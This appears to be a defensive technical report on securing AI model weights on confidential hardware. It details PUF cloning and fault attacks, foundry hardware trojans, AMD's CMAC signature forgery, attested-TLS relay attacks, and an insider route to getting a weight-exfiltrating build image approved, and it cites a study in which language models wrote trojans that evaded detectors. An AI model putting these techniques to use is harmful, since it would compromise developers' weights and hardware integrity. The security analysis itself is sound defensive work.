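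Earlier that year, the same laboratory had copied a PUF. Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013), in *Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions*, edited a second chip with a focused ion beam, which cuts away material on a microscopic scale. They trimmed or disconnected one transistor in each cell so that the cell would always start with the value they chose. The edited chip gave exactly the same response as the original, and its memory still worked normally. A recent review, *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026), nevertheless calls exact physical cloning infeasible. That is true of the random variation itself, which nobody can manufacture to order, but a verifier checks only the response, and an attacker can force a chip to give the right one.

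An attacker can extract a PUF's secret without a laser by inducing faults. *On the Effectiveness of the Remanence Decay Side-Channel to Clone Memory-based PUFs* (2013) describes an attack that works because SRAM briefly retains its contents after losing power. The attacker fills the memory with known values and cuts the power so briefly that only a few cells return to their natural start-up values. The chip then derives a key from bits that the attacker mostly knows, and the attacker can work out the remaining few from the chip's behaviour. Progressively longer cuts reveal the other start-up values. The researchers tested the attack on two SRAM PUFs in 65-nanometre chips. The attacker must be able to write to the memory that the PUF uses, so a designer can prevent the attack by giving the PUF its own memory, at some extra cost.

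SRAM PUFs are mostly not tamper-evident, although manufacturers advertise PUFs as destroying the key when an attacker opens the chip. Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2014) report in *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions* that an attacker can remove up to 99 per cent of a chip's thickness without changing the response. They see a conflict between reliability and tamper evidence, because a circuit built to give the same response despite heat, cold and ageing will also give it despite tampering. Some PUFs measure a protective coating around the chip, and their response does change when someone cuts through it.

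An attacker with fine probes may not need the key, because the chip computes on decrypted data and the attacker can read the plaintext from the wires after the decryption circuit. Helfmeier and colleagues conclude that a PUF adds "only a layer of obfuscation" against someone with that equipment.

### Locking a model to one chip

Several researchers have tried to tie a neural network to a particular chip, so that a stolen copy of the weights won't work elsewhere. The most direct method is to encrypt the weights with a key from a PUF. Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues propose this in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024), using an SRAM PUF and the AES cipher. The authorised device regenerates the key and decrypts the weights as it needs them. They rate the lock as infeasible to break for someone who has the locked model but not the chip. Their threat model excludes anyone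 with physical access to the authorised hardware, and they state that none of their mechanisms provides security on its own.

They also tested a simpler fingerprint on NVIDIA GPUs, the number of clock cycles a GPU takes to perform a long series of additions. The RTX 2080 Ti and the RTX 8000, which use the same die, took the same number of cycles, so the fingerprint identifies a family of chips rather than an individual chip. It also contains at most 20 bits, so an attacker would have to try at most about a million possibilities.

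Other schemes build the PUF into the hardware that runs the model. *Integrated Architecture for Neural Networks and Security Primitives using RRAM Crossbar* (2023) proposes a grid of resistive memory that produces the key, decrypts the weights and runs the network. Li and Merchant describe a similar design by Shao and colleagues, which decrypts weights in place during the computation but needs a dedicated PUF circuit, so it cannot be added to existing devices.

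A lighter option is to scramble part of the model instead of encrypting all of it. *RBNN* (2021) rearranges the parameters of a binary neural network, a very compact kind meant for small connected devices. Its key combines a user's key with one from the device's SRAM. In a 2025 scheme by Jiang and colleagues, which Li and Merchant also describe, the PUF adjusts only the settings that keep values inside the network in a normal range. The model gives accurate results only on an authorised device. However, according to *Device-Bind Key-Storageless Hardware AI Model IP Protection* (2022), an earlier scheme for image-recognition networks sometimes had to change the weights to suit the PUF, which affected the model's accuracy.

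These PUF schemes mostly address small networks on phones, sensors and similar devices. The projects aimed at large models use keys that don't come from PUFs. *LLA* (2025) locks transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, by shuffling intermediate values according to a secret key in the accelerator. It works on models that are already trained, but someone inserts the key into the chip. *CryptoTensors* (2025) encrypts the weight files of large language models and fetches the keys from a remote server, much like the key release described earlier.

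A PUF key can lock a two-terabyte model by encrypting K, the key that encrypts the weights, instead of the weights themselves. If a developer runs the model on 1,000 servers, encrypting the weights separately for each chip would take 2,000 terabytes of storage. Encrypting them once under K, and then encrypting K for each chip, would add only about 32 kilobytes to the original two terabytes. But the developer's keyholders would still have K, as in ordinary key release. The chip would also have to check which software is using the PUF key, so a PUF lock for a large model still needs secure boot or attestation.

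Developers cannot easily add a PUF to the chips they already own. Li and Merchant looked at software PUFs, which extract a fingerprint from ordinary components without new circuits. Start-up SRAM normally gives its fingerprint only while the machine boots. Memory chips can give one later, taking 3 to 90 milliseconds with the fastest method and one to six minutes with a more common one. G-PUF, from 2020, runs a GPU above its normal clock speed and uses the resulting calculation errors as the fingerprint. About 10 per cent of its bits changed between readings, the same error rate as in the worked example above.

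All these methods rely on low-level software to operate the PUF. Li and Merchant warn that an attacker who controls the operating system or firmware could query the PUF repeatedly, change its voltage or timing, replay old responses or alter the helper data. On a rented server, the cloud administrator has this control.

### Which attackers does a PUF affect?

A PUF is most useful against a thief who steals a device that is switched off. If the thief takes only the drives, the weights stay encrypted, though ordinary disk encryption with the key held elsewhere would do the same. If the thief takes the whole machine, the PUF prevents them from reading a key out of the unpowered chip. But if the device unlocks its own model at start-up, the thief can switch it on and run the model, even if they cannot copy it. A developer can prevent this by requiring approval from a remote key server at each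 start.

Counterfeit parts are the other case where a PUF helps. A fake chip has different random variation, so it cannot produce the response the verifier expects. Koeberl and colleagues proposed such a check for SRAM in 2011, using a theoretical model, and *Evaluation of a PUF Device Authentication Scheme on a Discrete 0.13um SRAM* assesses it with measurements from a real memory chip. The check costs less than inspecting parts by eye and testing them electrically, but it depends on someone honestly recording each chip's responses at the factory. It shows only that the chip is genuine, so it would not reveal an interposer beside it.

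For a running server, it makes little difference whether the key comes from a PUF. In Fabricked and DDRop, genuine hardware signed a false measurement, and it would have done the same with a PUF key. TEE.fail recovered a signing key by watching a program use it. In the voltage attack on AMD's security processor, the attackers ran their own program on the chip and collected the chip's secrets. A PUF would have regenerated its key for that program just as it would for AMD's. A researcher with authorised access to the weights, or an engineer who can change the approved software, does not need to extract the chip's key.

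## Which makers and handlers of the hardware must be trusted?

A developer who relies on a TEE has to trust the company that designed the chip, the factory that made it, whoever installed its keys, whoever can sign its firmware, and everyone who handled the server on its way to the data centre. Customers can check little of this themselves. Firmware signing has the worst public record, because keys have leaked and some chips have failed to check signatures properly. Malicious circuits in server chips are so far known only from experiments.

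| Stage | What the customer assumes | What happens if that is wrong | Could the customer notice? | Evidence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nobody added hidden logic | Someone who knows the trigger could take over the processor | Hardly ever, because the design is secret | Hidden keys in door cards; only experiments for processors |
| Fabrication | The factory built the design it received | The same, or the chip produces predictable keys | Only by destroying chips and comparing them with the layout | Experiments |
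| Key provisioning | Nobody copied the chip's private key | An attacker can forge attestation reports | No | No publicly known theft from a factory |
| Firmware signing | Only the maker can sign, and the chip checks properly | Altered firmware runs as if it were genuine | Sometimes, from version numbers and measurements | Several confirmed cases |
| Shipping and installation | Nobody changed the board or its parts | The server arrives with an interposer or altered firmware | Only for parts that have a key or that something measures | Documented interceptions of network equipment; disputed reports about servers |

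### Design and fabrication

Most companies that design chips, including NVIDIA and AMD, send the finished layout to a separate factory (a foundry) because few can afford their own. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) cited a forecast that a production line for the smallest transistors would cost $20 billion by 2020. Anyone who can edit the layout file before production can add a hardware trojan, which is a malicious change to a chip's circuits, to every chip made from it.

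In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013) showed how a foundry could tamper with a chip without adding any wires. Transistors depend on dopants, small amounts of other elements in the silicon. An inverter is a circuit that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. A foundry can make an inverter always output 1 by applying the wrong type of dopant to parts of it. The shapes and wires stay the same, so ordinary microscope images do not reveal the change.

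The researchers applied this to a design derived from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. They fixed most of its internal bits and left only 32 unpredictable. The generator encrypts these bits before it outputs them, so the output still looked random and passed a standard set of statistical tests. The generator also passed its own self-test. But someone who knows the fixed bits has to try at most 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possibilities, which takes up to 72 minutes at a million guesses a second.

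Such a trojan could expose a model's weights without touching the TEE. If the loading program relied only on a weakened generator for the randomness in its temporary key pair, a cloud provider that knew the fixed bits could record the encrypted K, find the private key by trial and error, and decrypt K.

A dopant trojan has no good way to stay dormant, so its effects may show up in testing. Yang and colleagues solved that problem for the attacker with a single extra gate, placed in an empty part of the layout. The gate contains a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. Each time a chosen wire switches, the capacitor's voltage rises by

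ΔV = C₁(V − V₀) / (C₁ + C₂)

where V is the supply voltage, V₀ is the capacitor's present voltage, C₂ is its size and C₁ is the size of a smaller capacitor that feeds it. Suppose V is 1 volt and C₂ is nine times C₁. Each switch then closes a tenth of the remaining gap, and the voltage passes half a volt after seven switches. Charge also leaks away all the time, so seven switches spread over a long period would have no effect.

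When the voltage passes a threshold, the gate sets the bit that gives a program full control of the processor. Ordinary software rarely switches the wire fast enough, but an attacker can write a program that does. Yang and colleagues had a simple open-source processor manufactured with this gate inside. Their program gained full control without help from the operating system, and a range of normal test programs did not trigger the trojan.

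### Finding a trojan

A defender can grind a chip down, photograph it with an electron microscope and compare the images with the layout. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* (2023) describes a test of this method on four chips. One researcher changed the layouts in 40 places after the chips had been made, and others searched for the differences. They found 37, with about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, the small ready-made circuits from which designers build a chip. All three misses were on the chip with the smallest features (28 nanometres).

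A better microscope would have solved only part of the problem. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the same images and caught every change from the 2023 test. But when they compared all the cells with one another, they found pairs that do different jobs and look the same. The 28-nanometre chip had five such pairs, the 40- and 90-nanometre chips had one each, and the 65-nanometre chip had only near matches. Most pairs were a cell and its opposite, such as one that passes a signal on and one that reverses it.

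An attacker who knows about these pairs can choose them on purpose. Dorschel and colleagues replaced two cells in the 28-nanometre layout of an open-source processor, so that the check on a program's privileges always passed. They simulated this chip but did not manufacture it. One foundry employee with access to the files could make such a swap alone.

The designer can fix this by leaving out the nine cell types that form the look-alike pairs. Doing so added only 0.013 per cent to the chip's area and 0.022 per cent to its power use. But only the designer can do this, and a customer who buys a finished processor doesn't receive the layout to compare it with. Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alike cells to become more common as features shrink, and today's AI chips have features much smaller than 28 nanometres.

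Defenders can test a chip without destroying it by comparing its power use with that of a trusted chip. In the journal version of the dopant study, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) report that such methods miss trojans more than 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the whole design. On a chip with 50 billion transistors, a trojan of five million transistors could therefore escape detection, and Yang and colleagues needed only one gate for theirs. Defenders also have to find a chip known to be clean.

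These methods cannot find a trojan that someone added during design, since the layout already contains it. For that, researchers have trained software to search the design code. *TrojanLoC* (2025) reports a score of 0.99 for picking out the affected module, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Other recent results suggest that such scores would not hold up on a real server chip:

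- **Size.** Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025), in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, trained three detectors on the usual small public examples and tested them on designs with up to 9.7 million connections. One detector could not even load the four largest designs. The best, which came from the same research group, was 49 to 70 per cent accurate and never located the exact trigger.
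- **Adaptation.** Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TrojanGYM*, had language models write trojans and revise them whenever a detector caught one. Up to 68.75 per cent escaped detection. An improved detector caught 60 per cent of the hardest set, where the earlier one had caught none. The newest model they used was Claude Opus 4.5, so an attacker today would have better help.

All these results come from trojans that the researchers planted. Becker and colleagues knew of no trojan in the field in 2014, and nobody has since publicly confirmed one in a server processor or AI chip. This is only mildly reassuring, because the available tests would probably not detect a well-made trojan.

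One confirmed backdoor is in a much simpler product, the contactless cards that open office and hotel doors. In *MIFARE Classic static encrypted nonce and backdoors*, the French security company Quarkslab describes a hidden key in a card that Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics released in 2020. Anyone who knows this key and has the card for a few minutes can recover all the keys its owner has set. Security Boulevard's *Backdoor in RFID Cards for Offices, Hotels Can Lead to Instant Cloning* (2024) reports a second key that works on older cards, including some from NXP and Infineon. Unlike a foundry trojan, the hidden access was part of the product's design, and its purpose is unknown. The 2020 card had been on the market for about four years before outsiders found its hidden key.

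### Who installs the chip's secret?

A chip's private key supports attestation only if no one has a copy. Someone has to create the key, put it in the fuses and certify the matching public key, and each step gives some people a chance to copy or fake the private key. A customer could not detect a copy because it produces the same signatures as the original.

NVIDIA's *Factory Secure Key Provisioning* describes a way to burn secrets into the fuses of Tegra chips in cars. The company that builds the device prepares and encrypts the secrets in a secure room. The factory passes the ciphertext to the chip, which decrypts it and burns the fuses. NVIDIA chose this design because the factory floor "may not have a high level of security".

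The transport key that protects the secrets must be in the chip before the chip reaches the factory. NVIDIA generates 64 transport keys and puts them in the chip's read-only memory. It assigns 46 to device makers, one each, and reserves the rest, including one for its own debugging. To share a key, an NVIDIA employee confirms the request with the device maker, for example by telephone. A hardware security module then encrypts the key for that device maker, and NVIDIA logs the request.

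The factory workers therefore do not need to be trusted with the secrets, but people at NVIDIA and the device maker do, because both companies hold the transport key. Anyone who obtains that key and the encrypted file can read the secrets before the product is sold. Someone who extracted the contents of the read-only memory from one chip would also have the transport keys of every device maker that uses the same chip model. Bittner and colleagues copied protected boot code and keys from a Tegra X2 in much this way.

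By contrast, each chip in NVIDIA's data-centre products, such as the H100, has its own private key. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* says that in its GB200 switch systems, each component's private key is stored only in that component. If that is true, there is no copy for an insider to steal, but the customer has to trust NVIDIA's claim.

An insider could still certify a false key. For the security chips in its switches, NVIDIA keeps a root certificate authority and an intermediate one at headquarters, and runs another at each manufacturing facility that certifies the devices directly. Someone who controlled a facility's authority could certify a key pair made on a laptop as belonging to a genuine device. NVIDIA can revoke the facility's certificate, but only after someone notices the fraud, and revocation may also affect genuine devices from the same facility.

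In a 2016 paper, Intel said that for SGX it stores a copy of one secret fused into each processor so that it can recognise the chip later. It said it tries to erase all its copies of a second fused secret, which encrypts the customer's stored data, but customers cannot verify the erasure.

No theft of attestation keys from a chip factory is publicly known, but researchers have repeatedly extracted keys from finished chips. The damage depends on how many chips share the key. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, reports that Mark Ermolov extracted the SGX Global Wrapping Key from Intel's Gemini Lake chips in March 2026. This key protects other keys in the chips' fuses, so the break affects the whole generation, and Intel cannot fix it with an update. Gemini Lake is a low-power consumer chip, and nobody has shown the same attack on Intel's current server processors.

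### Who can sign the firmware?

Firmware signing can fail because someone steals the key, or because the chip checks signatures badly. Google found the second kind of failure in AMD's processors and disclosed it in February 2025 as CVE-2024-56161. The processors are meant to accept only microcode updates that AMD has signed. As Unmitigated Risk notes, the signature check used an insecure hash function, so an attacker could load malicious microcode on a server running SEV-SNP.

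To save work, a signature covers a short hash of the data instead of the data itself. This is safe only if nobody can find other data with the same hash. According to Google's researchers, AMD had used CMAC, a function meant for two parties who share a secret key. In simplified form, CMAC goes through the data block by block:

xᵢ = E(k, xᵢ₋₁ ⊕ mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the i-th block, E is encryption under the key k, and the last x serves as the hash. Someone who knows k can also run the encryption backwards, with the decryption function D, and choose a block that leads to any value they want:

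mᵢ = D(k, xᵢ) ⊕ xᵢ₋₁

An attacker can therefore change the data and then add a block that makes the result match the genuine hash. Every processor needs k to make the check, and AMD had used the same key in several generations, an example published by the US standards institute NIST.

The attack requires administrator access to the host but no physical access, so a rogue cloud administrator could carry it out. Google's team demonstrated it by making the processor's random number instruction return 4 every time. The flaw affected Zen 1 to Zen 4 processors, and AMD later added Zen 5 to the list. AMD's fix changes the version numbers in the attestation report, so a key server can withhold K from servers without the fix.

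Computer makers have also lost control of their own keys. Intel's Boot Guard makes a processor check that the computer's manufacturer signed the first part of the start-up firmware, and fuses record which key is valid. In 2023, criminals published files stolen from the Taiwanese manufacturer MSI. Binarly, a firmware security company, found firmware signing keys for 57 MSI products and Boot Guard keys for 116. MSI cannot replace a Boot Guard key in computers it has already sold, because the fuses cannot change.

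The next year, Binarly reported a problem it named PKfail. American Megatrends, which supplies start-up firmware to many manufacturers, had included a test key labelled "DO NOT TRUST" in that firmware and expected them to replace it. Many did not, and someone had leaked the private half of one such key. The key controls secure boot, so anyone with the private half can approve their own bootloader. Binarly listed almost 900 affected device models from about ten manufacturers. A firmware update can replace this key, but not MSI's.

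These leaks mostly concern personal computers, but an attacker could use a similar leak against a TEE. Fabricked and Mior both require control of the start-up firmware. A board that accepts only firmware signed by the manufacturer is meant to prevent that. If the manufacturer's key leaks, an administrator can sign altered firmware and install it there. SEV-SNP's attestation report would not show the change, but a separate security chip that measures the start-up could reveal it.

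### From the factory to the rack

A server passes through assemblers, distributors, carriers and installers before it is put into use. De Meulemeester and colleagues list one way an attacker could exploit this, which is to fit the DDRop interposer or swap in a modified memory module while the server is in transit or being set up. Memory modules are an especially good place to hide something because they have no private key to prove their origin.

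The best-documented interceptions involve network equipment. In 2014, the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a 2010 internal document from the US National Security Agency. It describes how staff diverted shipments, installed hidden surveillance devices in the equipment and sent it on to the buyer. A photograph shows them opening a box from the manufacturer Cisco. The document shows that a state has done this to selected customers, but it does not cover AI servers, which did not exist in their present form in 2010.

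In a 2018 report that remains disputed, *Bloomberg Businessweek* wrote that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to Supermicro server boards that Apple and Amazon bought. All three companies denied it, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt them. Nobody has publicly produced an altered board. The report is therefore poor evidence that such an attack took place, although the attack is technically plausible.

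Counterfeit chips are a more ordinary problem. Becker and colleagues cite VisionTech, a broker that US authorities charged in 2010 with selling fake chips, many meant for train brakes, fighter jets and missile systems. A counterfeiter usually wants money rather than secrets, but the case shows that fake parts can reach buyers with strict requirements. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) describes how buyers can screen for recycled or relabelled chips by comparing their electrical measurements with those of a large group of chips. This can flag an unusual chip but is less able to identify what is wrong inside it.

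The baseboard management controller is a small separate computer on the server's board that lets staff restart the machine, watch its screen and replace its firmware remotely. It needs special attention because whoever controls it may be able to install altered start-up firmware without entering the building. In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium reported a flaw in American Megatrends' widely used controller software that let attackers skip the login. Three months later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed it as one that attackers were exploiting.

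A supplier who tampers with the controller should not be able to read a confidential virtual machine directly, because the TEE treats the rest of the board as untrusted. The danger is that the supplier could alter the start-up firmware, as attacks such as Fabricked require.

### Many administrators or a few vendors

A TEE moves trust from the people who run servers to the people who make them. Suppose a developer rents servers from three cloud providers, each with 200 administrators who could read a server's memory. Any of the 600 could copy the weights. TEEs from a single vendor should prevent this, but one vendor employee who can sign firmware or certify a key could then help an attacker at all three providers.

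For most developers this is still a good exchange, because the vendor's employee would also need the encrypted weights and a connection to the key server, both of which a cloud administrator often already has. Many vendors also divide the power to sign among several people. But a failure at the vendor affects all its customers at once, and a developer cannot avoid it by moving to another cloud that uses the same chips.

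A legal order could also require a chip maker to sign special firmware, which its chips would accept anywhere, whereas an order to a cloud provider covers the machines in that provider's buildings. In a similar case in 2016, a US court ordered Apple to write and sign software that would help the FBI unlock a suspect's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after it found another way in, so the courts never settled whether such an order is lawful. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, which make nearly all the confidential hardware discussed here, are American companies, so the US government has legal power over all three.

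A developer who distrusts a cloud provider gains little from its TEE if the provider designs its own chips, because the same company then controls the building, the firmware and the certificates.

### What the remedies leave in place

Several projects publish the design of a root of trust so that outsiders can look for mistakes and hidden functions. OpenTitan, which Google helped start in 2019, is an open design for a security chip. Caliptra, started by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, is a block that chip makers build into their own processors. Customers of either no longer have to assume that a secret design is sound. An open design could have exposed AMD's choice of CMAC much earlier.

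But a customer cannot tell whether a packaged chip contains the published design, and the rest of the processor remains closed. Open designs also don't secure key installation. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* says the chip's manufacturer must still program the fuses and issue the identity certificate, and it leaves the security of the equipment used for this outside its scope. Yang and colleagues also point out that publishing a chip's specification makes it easier for a foundry employee to find a place for a trojan.

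Customers can reduce their dependence on the vendor's certificates by issuing their own. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared designs for data centres, has a specification for this. When a server arrives, its owner checks the device's key against the vendor's certificate once, then certifies that key under the owner's own root. The key server then accepts only the owner's certificates, so it rejects a false key that someone at the vendor certifies later, but it still accepts a copy of the real key made at the factory.

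NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* says that customers can add their own certificate chains to the ConnectX-9 network card. But for the separate root-of-trust chips in its systems, NVIDIA supports only its own attestation certificates (NVIDIA, 2026).

Component attestation extends the check beyond the processor. Network cards, GPUs and other parts each sign a report about their own firmware, and the owner compares the reports with a list of what it ordered. The owner then no longer has to assume that nobody swapped a card or altered its firmware in transit. The check doesn't cover parts without keys, including memory modules and the board's wiring, and the owner still has to trust each component's maker. Component attestation may also add certificate authorities to the trusted computing base.

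Buying from a second vendor helps with supply problems, but it can make theft more likely. Every server needs the complete weights, so a thief has to defeat only the weaker vendor. Suppose each vendor has a 2 per cent chance per year of a failure that exposes the weights, independently of the other. A developer that uses one vendor faces a 2 per cent risk, and one that spreads its servers across two faces

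1 − 0.98² ≈ 4%

If the key server instead requires valid reports from two vendors' chips in the same machine, an attacker who can forge only one vendor's reports fails. This does not stop a trojan in the processor that decrypts the weights, because that processor has access to the plaintext whatever the other chip reports. If the vendors fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.02², or 0.04 per cent, but this assumption may not hold if they use the same foundry. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) proposes a way to score threats in which attackers at different stages work together.

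The most useful remedy against a secret legal order is to make every signed version public. Unmitigated Risk describes how Apple does this for Private Cloud Compute, its service for running AI requests. Apple enters each production build in a public log, and its devices will not communicate with servers whose measurements are not in the log. If a chip maker did the same for firmware, it could still sign a malicious version, but could not use it against one customer without leaving a record that others could find. The log would not help against reports forged with a copied key.

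The value of physical inspection depends on where the hardware was altered. If a foundry altered the layout, every chip it made from that layout carries the trojan. Destructively inspecting one chip may then be enough to find the trojan, if the inspector has the true layout and the altered cells look different. If someone tampered with one server out of 10,000 in transit, inspecting 100 at random gives a 1 per cent chance of finding it. A developer worried about interception therefore has to check the boards and memory modules of every server that will hold the weights, using photographs of a known good board for comparison, before the server receives a key.

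## What does a valid attestation report leave unproved?

A valid attestation report shows that a genuine chip signed certain measurements after the key server sent its challenge. Even if the chip has no flaws and nobody has forged the report with a stolen key or altered memory, the report does not prove where the machine is, whether the approved software is safe, or whether the weights contain a backdoor. The machine may also become unsafe after the check.

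### Which machine is at the other end?

An attacker can combine a genuine report from one machine with a connection to another. The TLS protocol encrypts most internet traffic. In attested TLS, the server also sends an attestation report, so the client can check the server's software before sending it a secret. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) did this for SGX by putting the report in the server's TLS certificate, which needed no changes to existing TLS software.

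A valid report doesn't by itself prove that the client is connected to the server the report describes. TEEs let the guest put data of its choice in one field of the signed report, and designers use that field to tie the report to the connection. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, examined seven options for what to put in the field, using ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. All seven allowed a relay attack, in which the client checks a genuine server's report but encrypts its data for the attacker.

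| Content of the field | Where it appears | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Random number from the client's TLS software | Meta's original design | To forward the client's first message |
| Random number chosen for attestation | No known system | The same |
| Early exporter, a value derived from the client's first message | No known system | The same |
| Server's public key | No known system | The matching private key |
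| Attestation number and early exporter | No known system | To forward the client's first message |
| Attestation number and public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, an industry prototype, Meta's updated design | The matching private key |
| Attestation number, public key and early exporter | A draft internet standard | The matching private key |

If the field contains only a random number, the attacker does not have to steal anything. The client connects to the attacker's machine and sends the random number. The attacker forwards it to a genuine server, receives a valid report containing the number, and passes that report to the client. The client accepts the report and sends its secret to the attacker.

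Adding the server's public key blocks this version of the attack. The server has to sign with the matching private key during the opening exchange (the handshake), and the attacker lacks that key. If the attacker obtains it, the attack works again.

The seven designs fail because none of the values depends on the secret that the two ends of a connection share. TLS creates this secret with a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which the GPU and its driver also use. For example, with base 2 and arithmetic modulo 11, if the client picks the exponent 3 and the attacker picks 4, their shared secret is 2¹² mod 11 = 4. If the attacker then picks 6 for its connection to the genuine server and the server picks 3, their shared secret is 2¹⁸ mod 11 = 3. A report tied to the server's secret, 3, would fail the client's check because the client's secret is 4.

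Sardar and colleagues propose tying the report to the keys that encrypt the handshake. This is an improvement, but a different key encrypts the client's secrets. That key depends on messages the server sends after its certificate, so a report inside the certificate cannot cover it. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026), a later draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues therefore urge developers to send the report after the handshake. The client must then withhold its secrets until it has checked the report.

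### How serious is the relay attack?

The public record of the flaw, CVE-2026-33697, covers Cocos AI, a system for running AI on confidential virtual machines. Securitricks' *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected, on both SEV-SNP and TDX, and rates the flaw's severity 7.5 out of 10. Cocos AI developers Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina accept the finding, but write in *TLS and TEEs* that the protocol is secure as long as the private key stays inside the TEE, so an attacker must first break the TEE's isolation. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, an entry in a security company's catalogue of flaws, also says that exploiting the flaw requires physical access or an advanced side-channel attack.

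Sardar and colleagues reply that an attacker can obtain a key in other ways. Software inside the virtual machine usually generates the TLS key, and the chip signs whatever that software puts in the report without checking how the software made the key. Some of AMD's Zen 5 processors could return numbers that weren't random enough while reporting success, and a virtual machine and its copy could generate the same key. An attacker might then guess the key without breaking the TEE.

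The draft also compares the score of 7.5 with Fabricked's 5.9 and concludes that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing. The scores are weak evidence for this because they leave out TEE.fail, which lets an attacker forge any report. TEE.fail has no score because Intel and AMD consider it out of scope. The researchers proved the relay attack in a formal model and did not take data from any live system.

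The relay attack is less dangerous for key release as described earlier, because the key server encrypts K with a public key that the chip has signed. An attacker who only forwards messages cannot read K, and one who has the temporary private key can decrypt K without a relay. The attack matters more to a developer who sends K or the weights over an attested TLS connection without this extra encryption, and to users who send private prompts to a model.

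Repairs have been uneven. The researchers first told a vendor on 7 October 2025, and the public record appeared on 26 March 2026. Privasys, which makes a similar system, moved some of its software to attestation after the handshake in September. Another Privasys flaw of the same kind, rated 9.1, followed in October, and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108268* (2026) lists the versions that fix it. In their September draft, Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) lists only older versions of Contrast as affected.

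Meta's system, Private Processing, serves WhatsApp, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The security firm Trail of Bits had audited it without finding the relay attack. Miladinovic and colleagues note that the audit did not use formal methods such as ProVerif.

### Can a machine prove its location?

Tying the report to the connection does not prove which machine the client has reached. Two servers that run the same approved image produce the same measurements. A dishonest host could divert a connection from a guarded data centre to a server with an interposer in its own workshop. The second server's report would be genuine and correctly tied to the connection.

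Several schemes add a statement about who controls the machine. *TEE Anchor* compares the main ones.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Where it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, which certifies a signing key for a particular cloud provider | SEV-SNP | Seems to be open only to cloud providers |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The server's owner | SGX and TDX | Tied to Intel's identifiers and software |
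| Proof of Cloud | The cloud provider, through a TPM | TDX, in the prototype | The TPM adds 300 to 550 milliseconds and its own weaknesses |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, which vote on entries in a shared register | Chips with a unique identifier | Registration can require witnesses to visit the machine |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that the client trusts | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA, which the team tested only in emulation | Relies on that organisation's guards and purchasing |

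TEE Anchor uses the unique identifier in each processor. The organisation reads the identifier when it installs a server and signs a certificate for it. The client later compares the identifier in the certificate with the one in the attestation evidence. This check works even against an attacker who has extracted a signing key from their own processor, because the chip maker's certificate links that key to the processor's identifier, which the organisation has not certified. The check took about 5 milliseconds in tests.

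The certificate shows who registered the processor, and the client infers the location from that. If the organisation that registered it sells the server without revoking the certificate, the new owner can pass the check. Clients also need a reliable way to get the list of processor identifiers. A developer that owns its servers can record each identifier on delivery, but one that rents virtual machines has to accept the provider's list.

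*TEE Anchor* argues that a proof of location also prevents relay attacks, since a guarded machine should not leak its private key. This assumes that keys leak only through physical attacks, but the software attacks on SEV-SNP and the faulty random numbers can also expose them. A developer therefore needs to tie the attestation report securely to the connection as well as prove the machine's location.

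### Is the approved software safe?

A reference value is the measurement that the verifier expects. If the reported value matches it, the machine has loaded the approved code, including any bugs in it. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-145606* (2026) describes a critical flaw, rated 9.2, in Contrast, whose virtual-machine images before version 1.26.2 automatically mounted or activated unverified plaintext content. These images still produce the measurement on the approved list.

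Software that checks reports can have bugs too. According to one advisory collected by Sardar and colleagues, Cocos AI could accept an SEV-SNP report even if the field that should tie it to the connection was empty. According to another, Contrast's automatically generated policies failed to detect some substituted software images.

Reference values are hard to keep up to date because one measurement often covers several components. Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* gives the example of a TPM register that depends on the firmware version, the processor's microcode and the start-up settings. With three firmware versions, four microcode versions and two sets of settings, a company would need 24 reference values for that register alone, one for each combination. If it misses one, it locks out a healthy server. If it stops checking the register to avoid this, altered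 firmware can pass.

The verifier also has to know which source code produced a measurement. With a reproducible build, compiling the same source with the same tools always gives exactly the same image, so an outsider can compile the published code and compare the results. Outsiders cannot do this with closed software. *Proof of Cloud* gives the example of the paravisor, a layer that a cloud provider can add inside a confidential virtual machine to help run it. Microsoft's paravisor was closed until the company introduced an open version, so customers could not calculate its expected measurement themselves.

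Without a reproducible build, one insider can get a malicious image approved even if the developer reviews every change to the source:

1. Two reviewers approve clean source code, which should produce the measurement m.
2. The engineer who runs the build machine changes it to add a few lines that copy the decrypted weights to an outside address.
3. The finished image has the measurement m′. The release script reads this value from the image and puts it on the approved list.
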